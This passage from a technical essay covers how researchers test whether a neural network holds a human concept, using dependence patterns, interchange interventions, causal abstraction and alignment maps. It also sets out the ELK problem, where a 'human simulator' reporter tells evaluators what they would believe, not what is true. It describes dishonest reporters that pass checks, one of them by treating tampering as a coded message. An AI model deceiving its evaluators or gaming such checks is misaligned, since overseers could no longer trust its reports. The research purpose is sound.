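Conditioning on the copy of A removes all the dependence in the two pairs that include A. For B and D, knowing A only halves the variance of Z, which leaves a correlation of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The average over the three pairs is 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the doctor's category, "severe". A tester who looked for the least dependence would therefore rank the copy of A, a thermometer reading, above a variable identical to "severe". If the tester had only A and B, the copy would tie with Z.

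A match should instead reproduce the concept's own pattern, which here is 0.27 in every pair. Z does not, because it is finer than the concept. To test whether a candidate is a finer version of the concept, the tester can split it where the doctor draws her line and recalculate. After the split, Z leaves 0.27 in all three pairs, but the copy of A leaves 0.33 in the pairs that include A and 0.41 between B and D, so it still does not reproduce the concept's pattern.

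The pattern is more distinctive when some effects follow the cause more closely than others, because a wrong candidate is less likely to match two different values by accident. For example, if the noise in D had variance 4, conditioning on "severe" would still leave a correlation of 0.27 between A and B, but only 0.15 in the pairs that include D.

With 1,000 records, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.03. The tester can resample the patients many times, recalculate both patterns, and see how much the difference between them varies. If the errors in the two correlations were independent, a 90% interval for the difference would extend about 0.07 in each direction. It will often be narrower, because both correlations come from the same patients. A tolerance of 0.1 per pair is therefore close to the smallest that 1,000 records can support, although it would usually be enough to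 exclude the copy of A and the sign of the sum. Requiring every pair to pass makes a true match more likely to fail, but it needs no correction for multiple testing, because each extra requirement can only make a false pass less likely.

### Training a network to screen off

Instead of searching an existing network for candidates, researchers could train one to produce them. In one informal proposal, a network receives several measurements, x₁ to xₙ, and outputs a variable Λ. Training minimises

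KL divergence of P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) from P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ),

and a second penalty limits how much information Λ carries, so that the network cannot succeed by copying its inputs. Researchers could try this on systems whose summary variables they think they already know, such as the Ising model or photographs of cats, and check whether the network finds the same ones.

For the three signs, one solution is a quarter of A + B + D plus random noise with variance 1/4. This variable has exactly the same joint distribution with A, B and D as Z has, so it leaves no dependence in any pair, and it carries only one bit of information about the signs. How coarse a variable the training would find depends on the weight of the second penalty, and nothing in the data connects that weight to the level of detail that people use.

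This solution also isn't the severity, since its correlation with Z is only 0.75. Splitting it at zero gives a label that leaves a dependence of 0.27 in every pair, just as "severe" does, but disagrees with "severe" for 23% of patients. No measure of dependence among A, B, D and the label can distinguish the two labels, because both have the same joint distribution with A, B and D.

More ordinary variables can also share a pattern. If the hospital sends every severe case, and no other patient, to the same ward, then "on that ward" agrees with "severe" for every patient in the records, so the two variables have the same pattern. Only a change in the hospital's practice, or an intervention, would separate them.

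Comparing the random label with the doctor's labels would reveal the problem if her labels were right. But suppose she never measures severity and calls a case "severe" when the three signs add up to more than zero. Her labels then leave a dependence of 0.13 between each pair of signs instead of 0.27, and the candidate that matches her labels perfectly is one that copies her rule.

### A network that models its evaluators

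*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things that the people training it cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in 2021 with the example of a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand.

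At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's information about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

A human simulator is a particular problem for tests based on human beliefs. If the doctor believes that fever and rash are independent given severity, an accurate model of her reasoning will contain a severity variable that makes them independent. The network could therefore satisfy every independence she believes in by modeling her, even if it represents the disease differently.

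Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a version of this problem. Some entrants in its competition suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary even when the video looks the same, because a direct translator's answers would vary this way. A human simulator can also earn this reward by using unrelated details of the predictor's internal state as random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. The random label similarly picks, for each patient, one of the severities that the three signs allow, with the right probabilities.

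The competition received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The organisers gave counterexamples to the main families of entries. These counterexamples are worst cases, reporters that would pass a given test while answering dishonestly, and they do not show that ordinary training would produce such a reporter.

Friedl and colleagues (2026) represent the training environment as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the value the system itself considers most probable. They prove that in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so it is reasonable to hope that rewarding true answers will produce honesty.

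But trainers can reward only what they judge to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every system that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. A system can learn to predict the mistakes of the doctor who adds up three signs, because they follow a simple rule.

The impossibility theorem mentioned earlier covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. It applies only to training strategies that do not distinguish between equally capable systems. A strategy that also examined the network's activations could distinguish between them, so the theorem does not rule out the kind of test described here. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. This assumption sets aside the tester's question of whether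 the network has a variable for "severe" at all.

One possible check uses measurements that the labellers never consulted. Suppose the records contain two more effects of severity, E and F, with the same amount of noise as the others. Conditioning on the true category leaves a correlation of 0.27 between E and F. Conditioning on the doctor's labels, which are based on the sum of A, B and D, leaves 0.34, and conditioning on the random label leaves 0.39. The tester has to get the 0.27 from a calculation or a better measure of severity, because the doctor's labels would give 0.34.

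The check can fail if the network models a better-informed evaluator than any who labelled its training data. The Alignment Research Center raises this objection to proposals to train a system on a series of increasingly careful evaluators in the hope that it will generalise to the truth. The system could instead generalise to the next evaluator in the series, who would also have looked at E and F.

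### Swapping values between inputs

A candidate could pass every check so far without affecting what the network does. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers often perform an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on two inputs, copy the candidate's value from one run into the other, and let the network finish its calculation. They then compare the output with the prediction of a human-understandable causal model for the same swap. The share of swaps for which the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

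For example, a person carries a one when adding 27 and 64 but not when adding 18 and 11. If a network works the same way, replacing its value for the carried digit in the first sum with the value from the second should change its answer from 91 to 81. In the doctor's model, severity affects fever and rash, and neither affects the other. Copying "severe" from one child's record into another's should therefore change the network's predictions of both. Changing its fever estimate alone should not change its rash prediction.

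*Causal abstraction* makes this comparison precise. We can change the detailed system, run it and translate the result into the human model's terms, or we can translate the change first and run the human model. If both methods give the same result for every starting condition and every permitted change, the human model is an exact abstraction of the system. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) allows the results to differ and measures the distance between them.

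Beckers and colleagues use El Niño as their main example. In earlier work, Chalupka and colleagues started from detailed wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific and learned a model with only a few states. One state corresponded to El Niño, which is conventionally defined using the average temperature in a rectangular region. The model was useful for predicting the effects of changes in the wind, but it was only approximately right. Beckers and colleagues also limit which changes the human model has to cover, since some have no clear meaning, such as changing a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume fixed.

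"Severe" needs the approximate version because setting a child's condition to "severe" does not determine exactly how severe it is. Among severe cases, Z has a standard deviation of 0.60. If we copy the exact severity from different severe cases into the same record, the predicted fever will also have a standard deviation of 0.60. This is the same spread that leaves fever and rash correlated within the category. Even a perfect match would show this much variation, so the tester should allow for it before treating inconsistent effects as a failure.

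Choosing the abstraction with the smallest error has the same weakness as choosing the candidate with the least dependence. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) describes a laboratory that rejects an abstraction with an error of about 0.385 in favour of one that has a lower error but only one variable and carries no information.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three criteria for when a variable represents a property: the variable must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the variable must be capable of being wrong. The third criterion is a reason to look at the candidate's mistakes. If the variable has the value for "severe" when a child is only mildly ill, the network's other predictions for that child should resemble its predictions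 for severe cases.

### Maps that can fit any network

Researchers seldom find a human-level variable in a single activation. They usually learn an *alignment map*, which converts the activations to new coordinates, and then swap one or more of them. Geiger and others proposed distributed alignment search, which trains the map so that the swaps have the effects predicted by the human model. In its usual form, the map can only rotate the activations.

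Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is meaningless if the map is unrestricted. They prove that, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. The proof rests on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can be set to produce any possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. A flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that produce that answer. A successful alignment may therefore reflect the map's computation rather than the network's, as with an overly powerful probe.

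They found the same problem in their experiments. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Among the Pythia models they used, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a flexible map, however, they could also align the algorithm with the models of 31 million and 70 million parameters. Before training, when the weights were random, the alignment was perfect for models of every size.

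Linear maps were more discriminating. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear maps but say they cannot justify this formally. They also found that a flexible map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names, so testing on new material can expose at least some false alignments.

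Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system performs almost any computation. They grant that the network implements the algorithm, since the map does give us control over the network's outputs, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, and a contrived map gives us little reason to expect the algorithm to predict that.

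Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the two answers agree. If the child has a general notion of "same", the method should also work when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. They consider this a partial justification for linear maps and expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

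High interchange intervention accuracy on familiar records supports a claim only about those records. To claim that the network has the doctor's concept, the tester needs the same map to work for patients from another hospital, without retraining the map.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can connect the same detailed model to the same simpler one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the detailed model represents each human-level variable. A tester who needs to monitor "severe" in particular should therefore check that maps trained from different starting points lead to the same candidate.

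### Variables that control a network without being used

Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The combination passes the swapping test even if the network never connects the two directions.

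A simplified version of their addition experiment shows how this works. Let u be 1 if a sum requires carrying a one and −1 if it does not, and suppose the rest of the network ignores u. A separate direction, v, is zero for ordinary inputs. Raising it by 2 adds ten to the network's answer, and lowering it by 2 subtracts ten. Now use the new coordinates

p = u and q = v − u.

For 27 + 64, u is 1 and v is 0, so p is 1 and q is −1. If we replace p with −1, its value for 18 + 11, and keep q fixed, then u becomes −1 and v = q + p becomes −2. The answer drops from 91 to 81, as it should if the network used p as its carried digit. A probe would also find that p matches the carried digit perfectly. But the answer changed only because the new coordinates tie u to v.

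*Parasite Features* reports such variables in real language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation to find a variable that controlled the carried digit in two-digit addition. They then removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the variable, but it is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

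Researchers deliberately searched Pythia-1B for an absurd rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The model does not follow this rule, but they found a variable that let them change the verb by changing the subject's gender.

They also moved the activations to many points on the plane found by the map and recorded how the output changed at each one. For the absurd rule and the carried digit, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the outputs, and the original inputs lay in a region where the output stayed the same. For the genuine rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. A tester can draw the same plot for "severe".

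The Alignment Research Center had described a related failure in theory. Demski proposed finding the smallest change to the predictor that makes the reporter change its answer to one question, rerunning the later parts of the predictor, and asking people whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. A dishonest reporter could check one part of the predictor for tampering. If it found any, it could treat the altered values as a coded message about the question being asked and give the answers a person would expect. Altering that part would be the smallest change, so the test would select it, and all the answers would be consistent.

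### Reaching a verdict

Researchers have already tried several of these steps on trained networks. They have fitted probes and sparse autoencoders, measured leakage in concept-based models, swapped values between inputs, removed candidate directions and tested alignment maps on new material. The procedure's central comparison is still a proposal. No one appears to have published a study that estimates the dependence a coarse human concept leaves between several effects and then checks whether a network's variable leaves the same pattern. The check with measurements that labellers never used is also a proposal, as is training a network to screen off measurements to recover human concepts. The results on eliciting latent knowledge described above are theorems and thought experiments.

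A first attempt should use synthetic data with a known Z, so the tester can see whether the procedure accepts the right variable and rejects the copies. With real records, a result will often have several possible explanations, and the tester can use the table to decide what to check next.

| Outcome | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate comes close to the concept's pattern | The network lacks the concept, or doesn't store it in a fixed place | Try other layers and a slightly more flexible probe, with a random network as a control |
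| Every pair shows less dependence than the concept leaves | The candidate is finer than the concept | Split the candidate at the human boundary and recalculate |
| Pairs that include one effect show none, and the others show more | The candidate copies that effect | Use a second, independent measurement of the effect |
| Every pair shows negative dependence | The network computes the candidate from the same effects | Use effects that the network did not receive |
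| Every pair shows more dependence than the concept leaves | The candidate is too coarse or too noisy | Look for a second direction that carries the missing information |
| One pair shows more dependence than expected | Those two effects share another cause | Ask the doctor what it might be, and condition on it |
| The pattern matches, but the candidate disagrees with the labels | The labels are unreliable, or a different variable has the same pattern | Compare both with a better measurement of the concept |
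| The pattern and the labels both match | The candidate is the concept, or a model of the people who labelled it | Use measurements the labellers never saw, and cases they got wrong |
| The pattern matches, but swapping the candidate's value changes nothing | The network does not use the candidate, or uses another copy of it | Repeat the swap in earlier and later layers |
| Swaps work, but removing the candidate does little harm | The map joined unrelated directions, or the network compensated | Plot how the output changes across the plane, and look for backup copies |
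| Swaps work only on familiar inputs | The alignment map overfitted | Use a simpler map and test it on new material |
| The intervals are too wide to compare the patterns | There are too few records | Report an inconclusive result and collect more |
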